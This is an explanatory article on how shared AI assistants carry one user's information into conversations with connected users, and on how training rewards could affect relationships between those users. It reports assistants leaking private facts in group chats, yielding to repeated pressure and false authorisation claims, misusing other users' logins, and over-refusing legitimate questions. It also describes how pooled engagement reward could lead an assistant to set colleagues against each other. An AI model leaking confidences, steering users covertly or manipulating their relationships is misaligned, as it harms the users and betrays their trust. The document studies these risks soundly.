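# Cross-user memory and an AI model's influence on relationships between its users

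## What it means for an AI model to remember across users

Cross-user memory means that what an AI model learned from one user affects what it later says or does for another. The first widely used chatbots kept no notes between conversations. Their makers have since added lasting memory, and in 2026 several began selling assistants that a whole team shares. When people who share an assistant also deal with each other, what it carries between them can affect their relationships.

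Suppose three partners, Ana, Ben and Chloe, run a small firm and share one AI assistant. On Monday Ana complains to it in private that Ben has missed two deadlines, and says she is thinking of taking the largest client away from him. On Wednesday Ben, who has noticed that Ana is short with him, asks it how to talk to her about his workload. Chloe, who has told it nothing about either of them, asks it for an agenda for Friday's partners' meeting.

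The assistant might answer Ben as if Ana had never complained. It might take her complaint into account, with or without mentioning it. It might also keep no record of Ana's words but still give Ben a certain kind of advice because its maker trained it on the reactions of thousands of people in her position. No published test has shown a deployed language model steering a relationship through cross-user memory. Whether one could depends first on what the system stores and where.

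### Where a system keeps what it gains from a user

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the text that comes next. The maker sets the weights during training, and they stay fixed in ordinary use, so a message from Ana doesn't change the model. The context changes from one reply to the next. It is the text that the software passes to the model for that reply, usually the maker's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the software has fetched. The model itself retains nothing from a conversation after it ends.

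Memory in today's assistants mostly works by adding to the context. The system saves text or records in a memory store outside the model's weights. During Ana's conversation, it might save the line "Ana is unhappy about Ben's deadlines". When a later conversation begins, the software selects entries that look relevant and copies them into the context, where the model reads them. Ana's privacy therefore depends on whose entries the software is designed to copy into whose context.

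Training can also change the weights. Users give a model's maker feedback when they press a thumbs-up button, accept a suggested edit or rephrase a question. The maker can convert this feedback into a reward, a number that scores each reply, and then adjust the weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model may not retain Ana's sentence, but her approval slightly changes how it answers everyone. Continual learning means updating a model's weights or saved notes from use after its release. Most large models still get new weights in occasional releases, though Cursor, a company that makes programming software, has used user responses to update weights much more quickly.

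Information from Ana can reach Ben's conversation in two ways, as text in his context or as a change in the weights that produce his answer. Memory designs fall roughly into four types. From the least sharing between users to the most, they are separate memories, a shared group space, a store pooled across users, and weights updated from everyone's use.

### Separate memories

Here the system keeps a separate store for each person and copies Ana's entries only into Ana's conversations. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has this kind of memory in its ordinary chat product. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists the people and places in a user's work and life among the things Claude keeps, so an entry about Ben in Ana's account is well within the intended use. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a harmless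 example of such an entry. When a user asks for an update to their manager, Claude already has a record of who she is and how she likes updates written. By default Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, but a grievance about a colleague's deadlines is in none of the categories Anthropic names.

These rules changed during 2026. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude's memory switched on 10 July from a daily summary to individual entries that Claude reads and updates during a conversation, and on 25 August the same memory began to serve both chat and Cowork, a tool for handing Claude longer tasks. Some Enterprise customers still have the older version, which differs in two ways that matter for Ana and Ben. Anthropic describes it as focused on work and doesn't list people among its contents. It also drops anything that came from a conversation the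 user deleted, while entries in the current version remain until the user deletes them individually. If Ana deleted Monday's chat in the current version, the note about Ben would remain.

ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's product for companies, also ties memory to the individual account. OpenAI says that people who merge a personal account into their company's workspace bring their old memories with them and cannot undo the merger.

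The memory itself passes nothing from Ana to Ben, but people can still pass on what it contains. Although owners of a Claude business account cannot open a member's memories, Anthropic includes memory entries in the data exports that administrators can run, and in a firm of three the administrator is probably one of the three. Ana's memory can also affect Ben through Ana herself. If the assistant's advice to her about Ben builds week after week on her note about him, it will affect how she treats him, even without cross-user memory.

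### A shared group space

A shared group space is a conversation, folder or channel that several people knowingly enter. Ben can read what Ana writes there, so the assistant's memory adds little to what he could find by scrolling up. The more interesting cases arise when a person enters the space and private material from outside it may come in with them.

A ChatGPT user can invite up to twenty people to a group chat. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT neither uses anyone's personal memory in a group chat nor makes new memories from it. That was the rule in November 2025, when OpenAI also said it was exploring controls that would let users choose whether memory applies. OpenAI suggested group chats for partners, roommates and coworkers, and even for "settling a friendly debate with an impartial referee". Private conversations can still reach the group,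 because when a user adds someone to an existing chat, ChatGPT copies that conversation into the new group. If Ana adds Ben to the chat she began on Monday, he can presumably read her complaint.

SpaceXSI, the maker of the Grok models, which many people still call xAI, has chosen nearly the opposite default for its personal Grok Bots, which are assistants with a lasting memory and a job. The 12 November 2026 version of SpaceXSI's *Create and manage Bots* explains that a Bot in a group chat can draw on what its user told it in private, and that a user who wants to keep something out should tell the Bot so. The Bot saves things without asking first, and because there is no screen for inspecting its memory, the user has to ask it in chat what it remembers. Other people's Bots do not get that memory, but everybody in the group can read what the Bot writes. Of the rules that these companies publish,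 this one makes it easiest for Ana's complaint to reach Ben. If she brings her Bot into a chat with him and Chloe, the Bot can draw on the complaint in its answers, and only the model's judgement about what to repeat, or an instruction that Ana remembered to give, keeps it from him.

Other group spaces share documents more than conversation. Shared projects in ChatGPT give collaborators the same files, instructions and conversation history, according to OpenAI. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Space, which holds pages that people and ChatGPT edit together, at its developer conference in September 2026. Keverenge (2026) reported in *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* that each collaborator works with their own ChatGPT and can turn an existing conversation into a page. Collaborators therefore share only the page. If Ana's ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on staffing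 with her Monday notes in its context, Ben would see the paragraph but not the notes. Space was first available on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on 20 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users*.

Claude Tag, announced in June in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), works inside Slack, a workplace messaging service. One Claude answers everyone in a channel and builds up notes on the work. It keeps these notes by channel, not by person. Anthropic explains that anyone in the channel can ask what Claude has saved and correct it, and that Claude keeps separate notes for one-to-one messages, so a complaint Ana sends it directly stays in that conversation. But suppose Ana and Chloe discuss Ben in a private channel and later open it to the firm. Under the earlier rules, in Anthropic's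 *What Claude Tag remembers*, new sessions in that channel no longer read the notes from when it was private. Under the current documentation, Claude continues to read those notes in the channel, so Ben could join and ask what it has saved.

### A store pooled across users

With a pooled store, the system saves an entry during Ana's conversation and reads it during Ben's, although Ben never saw what she wrote. The entry might be her full complaint, a summary ("Ben has trouble with deadlines"), or an instruction without its reason ("check the dates in Ben's drafts"). In the last two cases, Ben notices at most that the assistant checks his dates more closely. Researchers have measured leaks between users through stored memory in experimental systems.

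Makers try to pool only what concerns the work. ThoughtSpot, a software company, says that its data-analysis assistant, Spotter, shares definitions and step-by-step recipes with all users but keeps a person's role and goals personal. In ThoughtSpot's example, a user with permission to manage memory asks for results in a table and, in the same message, mentions which event the company counts as adoption of the product. Spotter saves the table preference to that user's personal memory and the definition to the shared one. "Ben's figures need a second look" would be harder to sort, because it is both a useful fact about how the firm works and Ana's opinion of her colleague.

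Grok Team Bots have the same two-part design, which SpaceXSI has described in several ways since the launch on 28 September 2026. A Team Bot is one Bot that a whole team talks to. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) promised private conversations, separate context and memories for each user, and shared skills. Digital Matters' *What Are Grok Team Bots?* (2026), an outside guide from October, already listed a team memory alongside private notes for each person. On 2 November, SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) advertised Bots that learn from everyone they work with, including "how each person contributes". In its more careful documentation of 12 November, SpaceXSI says that a Team Bot can learn things for the whole team, that the owner or a Manager approves what it learns from teammates, and that it saves nothing "about you personally" for the team.

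These statements may well be consistent, but they don't settle Ana's case. The promise covers what the Bot learns about the person it is talking to, and Ana was talking about somebody else. Her remark that "Ben misses deadlines" could count as personal information or as knowledge about the team, and whoever approves the entries would decide which. If Ben owns the Bot, he would be the first to read it. Files can also carry information between users, without the Bot learning anything. According to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, whatever the owner or a Manager adds to a Team Bot is available in every teammate's chat, which would include a performance review uploaded by mistake.

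Claude Tag also has pooled memory, but Anthropic has tightened the rules for sharing it. Previously, Anthropic automatically shared memory from public channels across the workspace, so someone asking in the analysts' channel could get a decision from the data engineers' channel. Now a note about one channel stays in that channel's notes. Only information that applies across the organisation belongs in a separate set of workspace notes, which Claude can add to from any public channel and reads in every channel, including private ones. A remark about Ben's deadlines in a public channel should no longer appear in other channels, provided that Claude files it correctly.

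Tencent, the Chinese internet company, released a beta of Team Memory in August 2026 for teams that work through AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, described a shared hub where the agents read conversation memory, procedures, documents and maps of code. Each item can be private, open to the team, open to certain users, roles or agents, or reserved for one agent. New items are private by default, so someone has to choose to share them. The conversation memory turns conversations into a lasting profile of who a user is and how they work. On Tencent's own benchmark, agents applied that profile correctly after long use 76% of the time, up from 48% before Tencent added this layer.

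Kerner found nothing in Tencent's documentation about how to correct or expire an entry that other agents have already read, or how to resolve conflicts between two agents' memories. If Ana opens her agent's memory to the team and later makes peace with Ben, the other agents may keep using her old account of him.

### Weights updated from everyone's use

Training a model on everyone's use creates no memory entry that anyone can look up, correct or approve. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* reported that OpenAI and Continua, a company that puts a bot into people's existing group chats, can both train future models on those conversations, though both promise to remove identifying data first. Business customers can often keep their data out of training. SpaceXSI states that it does not train on customer data from Grok Bot when Privacy Mode is on, and that the system defaults to not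 training when it cannot verify the setting.

With the names removed, Ben is unlikely to learn from the model that Ana in particular complained about him, though models do sometimes reproduce rare passages from their training text. The larger effect would be on the model's habits. If people who complain about a colleague tend to approve of replies that take their side, training on their approval makes the model more likely to take a user's side. When Ben gives his own account of the same quarrel, the model can take his side without revealing anything Ana said, and both of them go into Friday's meeting a little surer that they are right.

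Updated weights come last in the order because they let the largest number of people affect Ben's answer. But they are a poor channel for any one secret. A pooled store for three people transmits a particular complaint far better than weights shaped by hundreds of millions of people. One firm has almost no effect on such a model unless the maker trains a version on that firm's data alone.

### Why it matters that the users know each other

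If Ana's complaint had reached a user in another country who will never meet her or Ben, it would have been a breach of confidence, but the assistant would have had no relationship to influence. Connected users are users of one system who also deal with each other, for example as colleagues, friends or partners. What the assistant does for one of them affects another, and the effects often come up in later conversations with the assistant. Ben follows its advice, Ana reacts, and on Thursday she asks it why Ben has been acting oddly.

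People already consult assistants in roughly this way. David Petrou, who founded Continua, told Axios that he often hears friends answer one another's plans with what ChatGPT told each of them, which he called "dueling ChatGPT responses". In Salesforce's promotional column *Ask (a New Manager’s) Slackbot*, a manager asks a workplace bot how to make a small team feel valued and respected, and the bot draws on an employee's real Slack conversations. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, so the colleague someone asks about will often be a user too. In team products this is close to certain, because the people who talk to a firm's Team Bot mostly work at the same firm, whereas two random users of a consumer chatbot are almost always strangers. Companies are selling pooled stores, the arrangement that carries particular facts best, to the customers whose relationships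 those stores could affect.

Leverage over a relationship is the ability to change how two users treat each other through what the model tells, withholds from or does for each. Three questions about it are easy to confuse: what information the model has, what its training rewards, and what it can do. The memory stores and their permissions determine what information the model has when it answers Ben. A model could have Ana's complaint in its context without having been trained on the reactions of people in such quarrels, and so have no trained tendency to use the complaint on the two of them. Conversely, a maker that keeps memories wholly separate but trains on everyone's ratings could reward habits that set colleagues against each other, or that smooth things over, even if the model had no record that Ana and Ben had met.

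To steer Ana and Ben deliberately, a model would have to recognise that the Ben in Ana's messages is the man now typing, pursue the same aim across separate conversations, and predict how each will react to what it writes. An assistant that only answers questions would also have to wait for Ben to ask one. But Anthropic says that Claude Tag, with its "ambient" setting on, brings up information unprompted and follows up on threads that have gone quiet, and SpaceXSI advertises Bots that bring people in when a decision needs their judgement. Such an assistant could put the question of who handles the firm's largest client on Friday's agenda before Chloe had thought to ask.

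## How one user's information reaches another through stored memory

Ana's complaint can affect what the assistant tells Ben only if the system writes some of it down on Monday, keeps it until Wednesday and finds it when Ben asks his question, and the model then uses it. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle with three functions, and the complaint can spread, change or stop at each of them.

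### The path of a complaint

Let S(t) be the contents of the memory store at time t. After each interaction, the system updates the store with a write function W:

S(t+1) = W(S(t), u, x, y, a)

Here u is the user, x is what the user typed, y is the assistant's reply and a is any action it took, such as sending an invitation. When a later user u′ makes a request x′, a read function R selects part of the store:

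z = R(S, u′, x′)

The model, f, then produces a new reply and any new actions from the request and that selection:

(y′, a′) = f(u′, x′, z)

On Monday, u is Ana and x is her complaint. W may not store her exact words. Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem rewrite conversations into short "facts". In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found that this rewriting can turn a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated assertion. In Kwon's test settings, agents acted on such assertions as if someone had verified them, and granted every request that went beyond the user's clearance. Ana said that Ben had missed two deadlines and that she was thinking of taking a client away from him, but the entry might read "Ben misses deadlines. Ana is reassigning the largest client."

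The entry then stays in S, perhaps for longer than Ana would like. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on how assistants affect people other than their user, reports that deletion, redaction and access controls in multi-user memory did not always work consistently for different users. Ana could delete the complaint from her own view while some version of it remained in Ben's.

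On Wednesday, u′ is Ben and x′ is his question about how to discuss his workload with Ana. A typical R compares the request with each entry by meaning and returns the closest matches. Workload is close in meaning to deadlines, so Ana's entry is a likely match. It might also match Chloe's request for an agenda, because the firm's largest client is an obvious subject for a partners' meeting. R takes the user's identity as an input, so a designer can stop it from returning Ana's entries to anyone else. Without that restriction, whether Ana's information reaches another user depends on what the model does with z.

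The model could tell Ben about the complaint, with or without Ana's name. This is disclosure, and Ben can be hurt by the complaint, dispute it or ask Ana about it. Or the model could use the complaint to shape its advice without mentioning it, which is silent influence. For example, it could advise Ben to bring Ana a delivery schedule before he asks for less work. Even if the advice is good, Ben cannot answer a complaint he hasn't heard, and he will take the advice as an outsider's view of his situation when part of it is Ana's. Researchers already study both effects in the memory of a single user. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports that some benchmarks now test whether a saved fact leaks into an unrelated conversation, and others test whether it makes the assistant more inclined to agree with its user.

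Disclosure is much easier to detect than silent influence, because someone who knows the secret can look for it in the reply. Detecting silent influence requires knowing what the model would have told Ben if Ana had never complained.

### Influence without disclosure

Yang and colleagues made this comparison for ordinary office and database work. They took tasks that an agent completed correctly with a clean store. For each one, they added one harmless conversation with another user and ran the task again to see whether the result changed. None of these users was an attacker, although outsiders can also plant entries in a shared store on purpose.

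The researchers wrote 34 source conversations, each containing an instruction that made sense for the person who gave it. They paired each conversation with up to three later tasks and ran every pair three times, always with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tested two systems. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, and reuses earlier questions and their solutions as examples. The researchers ran it on two medical databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. MURMUR simulates a Slack workspace in which one assistant sees everyone's conversation history.

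They call the resulting errors contamination and divide them into three types. In semantic contamination, the agent carries over one user's meaning of a term. For example, one user says that "last year" means the past twelve months, and the agent applies this definition to another user who meant the calendar year. In transformation contamination, the agent carries over one user's way of processing or presenting a result. One user asks for hospital visits as "zero" or "nonzero", and the next user asks for a count but gets the word "nonzero". In procedural contamination, the agent adopts one user's way of working as the default. The table gives the percentage of later runs whose output changed, and the overall percentage after the researchers added a cleaning step.

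| Shared state | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall | Overall after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59 | 69 | 44 | 60 | 41 |
| eICU | 89 | 67 | 64 | 71 | 33 |
| Slack | 83 | 20 | 67 | 57 | 6 |

These high rates measure how often GPT-4o misapplied another user's instruction once it was available. They do not mean that 57 to 71% of answers in a real firm would be wrong, because the researchers chose later tasks that resembled the source conversations. The hospital system's store also held only five entries, and the agent retrieved four of them, so it was almost certain to retrieve the new one. In a store with thousands of entries, R would often return something else.

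The experiment tested task errors, not effects on relationships, but some of those errors concern people. In one Slack case, a user agreed that the assistant should leave out messages containing links when it counted activity, because such posts are usually automated. When a later user asked for a ranking of everyone by number of messages, the assistant again left out messages with links. A colleague who shares many links would rank lower, and neither the colleague nor the person reading the ranking would know why. Similarly, if Ana had told a shared assistant to count a draft as late unless it arrived a day early, Chloe might later ask which projects ran late and get a list that names Ben repeatedly.

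Many of the failures were also hard to notice. On eICU, almost all contaminated runs produced a confident wrong answer. On MIMIC-III, whose tables are more complicated, 41% of the failures produced no answer, which is easier to notice.

In the cleaning step, GPT-4o rewrote each interaction before the system saved it. Its instructions were to keep the core task and the facts, remove personal preferences and local rules, and save nothing if it could not separate the two. This nearly eliminated contamination on Slack, where the stored memory was conversation. It worked less well in the hospital system because GPT-4o removed an instruction from an entry's text but left it in the saved code. One user had asked for the size of the change in a patient's breathing measurements, regardless of direction. GPT-4o deleted that condition from the text, but the saved code still subtracted the lowest reading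 from the highest. The next user, who wanted the ordinary change from first reading to last, got 26 when the right answer was −1. Procedural contamination on MIMIC-III fell only from 44% to 41%, since a way of working can shape a whole program without appearing in any one line.

Suppose a cleaner removes the words of Ana's complaint but keeps a useful habit the assistant formed in the same conversation, such as checking every date in Ben's drafts. This prevents disclosure, but it also removes the only text that could have shown Ben why the assistant treats his work differently. Cleaning of this kind could replace a leak with hidden influence, though nobody has tested it on entries about people.

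### Whether Ben may know

Ana might tell Chloe about her complaint over lunch, and she may intend to raise it with Ben herself on Friday, so the complaint is not secret in every setting. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting where the information was shared. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) describes a flow by its sender, subject, recipient, type of information and transmission principle, which is the condition under which sharing is appropriate.

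When Ana complains to the assistant about Ben, she is the sender, Ben is the subject, and the assistant is the recipient. The condition is presumably that the assistant will use her words to advise her. If it repeats them to Ben, the type of information and the subject stay the same, but the assistant becomes the sender, Ben becomes the recipient, and the purpose changes. A simple rule against revealing people's personal information to others would not protect Ana, because the information appears to be about Ben, who is now also the recipient.

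Ebead and colleagues also simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another tried to obtain it. They varied whether the situation called for the information and whether the person asking was entitled to it. With their baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the holder always refused when neither condition held and always shared when both did. It made more mistakes when the situation called for the information but the person asking wasn't entitled to it, for example when a student was due a refund and a fellow student asked for the bank details. Similarly, Ana's complaint would help the assistant answer Ben well, but he isn't entitled to hear it.

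*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in agents that a team shares. Its benchmark has 265 workplace scenarios and labels each fact separately for whether the task needs it and who may see it. A scheduling agent may need to know that an employee is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Every task can be completed without revealing inappropriate information, but agents still revealed it, and did so more often when it looked relevant to the task than when it plainly wasn't. Adding memory made them better at choosing facts that suited the task but worse at keeping facts from people who should not have them.

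*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens when Ben asks about Ana. It uses 40 simulated sessions in which two people share a virtual room with an assistant. Each person had eight recorded attributes, such as tastes, habits and values, of which four came up in conversation and four appeared only in the person's profile. When one person asked about the other, access to both profiles improved the answers, but the assistant also used attributes that the other person had never mentioned, in up to 45.3% of one model's answers. A privacy instruction reduced this, but the strictest version also made the assistant refuse questions whose answers were already public. The three models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the figure is weak evidence about the best current assistants. Larger models would still face the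 conflict between usefulness and privacy, since an answer about Ana is often useful to Ben because it includes something she hasn't told him.

Larger models have the problem too, at least in group chats. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that speak for one person in a workplace group chat, much as a Grok Bot can when its user brings it into one. The researchers generated 562 conversations among teams of 20 coworkers. The assistant had notes on its user that mixed private matters, such as an illness or an immigration problem, with practical constraints, such as a need to avoid extra shifts. Each conversation ended with a colleague asking a reasonable question, and a careless answer would reveal the private matter. Another model judged whether the assistant's reply revealed or clearly implied the private detail.

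All seven models leaked often, from 39% of conversations for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69% for Qwen3 8B, with GPT-5.5 at 49%. To test whether the group itself mattered, Ruzzetti and colleagues compared group chats with one-to-one conversations on the same material, this time telling the assistant who should not learn the secret. GPT-5.5 leaked in 14% of the one-to-one conversations and 27% of the group ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10% and 23%. Only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did slightly better in the group, and it leaked around 60% of the time in both settings.

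The researchers then asked the models simpler questions about 200 of the conversations: who was participating, who already knew the secret, and whether it was appropriate to share. The small Llama models often failed to keep track of who was present. The strongest models frequently answered all of these questions correctly but still leaked the secret, so they had less trouble understanding the norm than following it while doing another task. A strict privacy instruction cut GPT-5.5's leak rate from 49% to 9%, but it also cut the share of replies that used the person's legitimate preferences and constraints from 82% to 66%.

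In MuPPET and the virtual-room study, each secret is about the person it came from. Ana's complaint is harder to classify because it came from one partner and is about another. People also differ in what they consider private. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test that plants personal facts in an agent's working files and takes each user's privacy labels from real survey responses, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user but not for another. The test then checks whether the fact reaches the user's own memory store or someone else's. A fixed list of sensitive subjects, like the one Anthropic uses for Claude's memory, can't account for these differences.

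### Several people with different claims

The example so far involves one secret and one occasion to reveal it, but Ana, Ben and Chloe will use their assistant for months and will sometimes want incompatible things from it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that current models are poorly prepared for this because developers train them on conversations with a single user. The interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different people, so Ana's and Ben's messages would both arrive as "user" text with a name in front.

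Muses-Bench tests 26 models in three situations. In the first, several people give instructions that may conflict, and the model has to follow those with the highest authority. Nearly every model carried out instructions less accurately when they conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94% to 87%, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86% to 62%. These models had a stated ranking to follow. The benchmark doesn't give a right answer for an assistant shared by three equal partners when Ana asks it to move a client and Ben asks it to leave the client where it is.

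In the second situation, the model controls access to something like a salary database, which an HR director may ask about and an engineer may not. Some of the simulated users without permission tried pressure, role-play or false claims of authorisation, for up to ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 out of 100 for privacy in the first round and 91.1 by the last. A model can therefore pass a single-question test and still give in over repeated interactions, which are normal in an office.

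Some models protected privacy by being unhelpful. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people entitled to an answer. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 and 92.9, so a model can do well on both. In the third situation, scheduling a meeting among people with different calendars, GLM-5.3 was again the best but failed about one time in five.

Leaks were more likely in a crowd in MuPPET, but the effect differed between models when Yang, Zhu and colleagues repeated the access test on four models with the other speakers removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 20 points of privacy over the conversation with others present and 7 when alone with the attacker. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing with others present but leaked in 32% of conversations when alone with the attacker. Perhaps the legitimate users' requests reinforced the rules when others were present. A model's behavior in the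 partners' shared channel therefore doesn't predict how it will treat Ben in private.

### Recording whose information it is

If models have trouble keeping people apart, one remedy is to write down whom each entry belongs to. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied this with login details, which make mistakes easy to detect. They worked in AppWorld, a simulation with 99 users who have accounts for shopping, email and payments. A shared store held 763 past logins. The researchers separated three events: another user's login reaches the model's context, the agent acts with it, and that other user's account changes. The chance of harm is then a product:

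P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(use, given exposure) × P(change, given use)

The retrieved notes included someone else's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required, but agents rarely used one. An agent running on a DeepSeek model did so in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Counting only the logins that reached the agent's context would have greatly overstated the danger.

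When the researchers replaced the user's login for one app with another person's valid login, worded as the user's record, seven models used it in 80 to 94% of runs, and in up to 43% of runs the other person's account changed. Naming the owner in the line that contained the login almost ended this misuse. In matched runs that differed only in whether the notes named the owners, misuse fell from 92 of 305 to 1 of 305. The position and form of the name mattered. An owner tag at the end of the line hardly helped Claude Sonnet 5, which still misused the login in 28 of 35 runs, down from 31. When the researchers named the wrong owner, much of the misuse returned.

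The same three events apply to Ana and Ben. The exposure is of her complaint, the use is a changed answer, and the harm is a change in how they treat each other. Most experiments in this area measure exposure or use, and none described here measures a change in how people treat each other. The comparison is limited because a login has one rightful user, while Ana's complaint has a contributor and a subject who are different people. If the entry names Ben as its owner because it is about him, the label might make the model more likely to use the complaint in his conversation.

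These results are also in some tension with Kwon's, in which naming the source of a claim made no difference and only the confidence of the wording did. The two can be reconciled because they address different questions. So and colleagues told the agent whose account a login opened, which is enough to decide whether to use it for the person asking. Kwon varied who had made a claim, but knowing that does not establish whether the claim is true. A label saying that an entry came from Ana may help the assistant keep it out of Ben's conversation, but it may do little to stop the assistant from believing her when Chloe asks how Ben is getting on. Kwon found that an "unverified" tag did not help either, though a second source restored correct decisions, and in a quarrel between Ana and her partner Ben, the obvious second source is Ben.

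### The case for sharing

Given these problems, a firm might prefer to keep every user's memory separate, but then each person's assistant has to learn everything for itself. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system meant to avoid this. ShareMem separates experience (reusable ways of doing a task) from preferences (what a particular person wants). It replaces personal details in the experience with blanks before adding it to a shared pool. A shared note on ordering food might list allergies, address and choice of drink as details to find out. The agent then fills in the blanks from the current user's own store and cannot search anyone else's.

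The researchers used four models and three benchmarks to compare ShareMem with otherwise matched agents that learned only from their own user. On recorded web-browsing tasks, ShareMem raised the share of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points. On personal service tasks such as deliveries and travel, it raised average success by about 1.8 points. On coding tasks that spanned several sessions, it raised scores by 0.2 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

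These improvements are modest and depend on how much relevant experience the user's own agent already has. Sharing added 4.1 points when the agent had no experience of the website, 1.3 points when it had relevant experience for about half of the tasks, and nothing when it had experience for nearly all of them. A new employee would benefit more than a partner who has used the assistant daily for a year. A firm of three people who do similar work may not gain much.

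Hu and colleagues also tested a version that let agents see other users' preferences. They labelled each preference with its source, described other people's preferences as weak hints, and told the agents to put the current user's first. In the service tasks, average success was lower than with ShareMem for all four models. The researchers then had a model examine 6,809 failures in which an agent had seen somebody else's preferences, and confirmed that the agent had applied the wrong person's choice in 235 of them, about 3.5%. One agent booked and paid for a business-class flight for a user who needed economy, because another user liked business class. Another ordered hot milk tea for someone who wanted extra ice, and attributed the choice to that user's own earlier preference. The second error is worse than silent influence because the user was given a false reason for the decision.

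Separating experience from preferences would keep Ana's taste in report formats out of Ben's work. How such a system should handle her complaint, which is neither a procedure nor a preference, is less clear. Replacing the details with blanks might produce a sensible general rule, such as "before assigning a major client, check the lead partner's record on deadlines". Among thousands of users, that rule would reveal nothing about anybody. But Ana's firm has three partners, and only one leads the largest client's work and has just missed two deadlines, so the rule could identify that partner to colleagues.

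## Why learning from connected users can reward changing their relationships

Once Ana's complaint is in the context, how the model tends to use it depends largely on what its training rewarded. A maker's way of adding up results from different users could unintentionally reward an assistant for changing how Ana and Ben treat each other.

### The spillover model

A spillover is the effect of what the model does for one user on another user's behaviour or ratings. Statisticians have studied spillovers for a long time in other settings, such as vaccines that protect the neighbours of the people who get them. In *Learning to target with network interference*, Wang, Bastani and colleagues (2026) use a simple model that also fits a shared assistant:

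reward(i) = sum over j of X(i,j) a(j)

Here reward(i) is the average result the system records for user i, such as a rating or an amount of use. The term a(j) is what the system does for user j, and X(i,j) is how much that action changes user i's result. When i and j are the same person, X(i,j) is a direct effect, such as the effect of advice to Ben on his rating. When they are different people, it is a spillover, such as the effect of advice to Ben on Ana's use of the assistant. Ben may affect Ana more than she affects him, so X(Ana, Ben) and X(Ben, Ana) can differ.

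Suppose Ben asks the assistant how to talk to Ana about his workload. The assistant can either give him neutral advice, a(Ben) = 0, or side with him against Ana, a(Ben) = 1. A reply about how unreasonable she is doesn't help him much, so his rating is 0.1 lower than for neutral advice. But he goes into the conversation angrier, they quarrel, and Ana returns to the assistant to complain, which raises her use by 0.4. These numbers are invented and put ratings and use on one scale.

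If the maker credits each reply only with the result for the user who received it, siding with Ben scores −0.1, so training discourages it. If the maker instead pools the reward by adding up the results for everyone, siding with Ben scores −0.1 + 0.4 = +0.3, so training encourages it.

Pooled reward can encourage reconciliation as well as quarrels. Suppose the assistant instead tells Ben to apologise for the missed deadlines. He dislikes the advice, and his rating again falls by 0.1. If the partners make up and start planning projects together with the assistant, Ana's use may rise by 0.4, and pooled reward encourages the reconciliation just as it encouraged the quarrel. If they make up and simply talk to each other more, her use may fall, in which case pooled reward discourages the reconciliation.

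| What the assistant does for Ben | Effect on Ben's result | Effect on Ana's result | Credit per user | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with him, and they quarrel | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Urges an apology, and they plan more work with the assistant | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Urges an apology, and they need the assistant less | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Per-user credit discourages all three, including the apology. Limiting credit to each user's own conversation therefore has a drawback, since it also removes any reward for advice that Ben dislikes but Ana benefits from. It doesn't prevent harm to the relationship either. If Ben liked having the assistant on his side, his rating would rise, and per-user credit would reward siding with him regardless of what happened to Ana. The damage would be a side effect of pleasing Ben, whereas under pooled reward Ana's reaction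 is part of what earns the reward.

The result also depends on how much the maker counts use. If use has a weight w relative to ratings, siding with Ben scores −0.1 + 0.4w, which is positive only when w is above 0.25. OpenAI, for example, says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. It also says that its goal isn't to hold people's attention, and it doesn't say that return visits enter the training reward. But such a count doesn't distinguish a return visit from Ana after a good week from one after a quarrel.

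### Why ordinary training mostly hides the spillover

A learning system may never find a reward that is available to it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for this. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system's outputs change its future inputs, including its users. Ana's extra visits after the quarrel are an example. The shift need not be bad. For example, a collision alarm that works well changes its future data by making crashes rarer.

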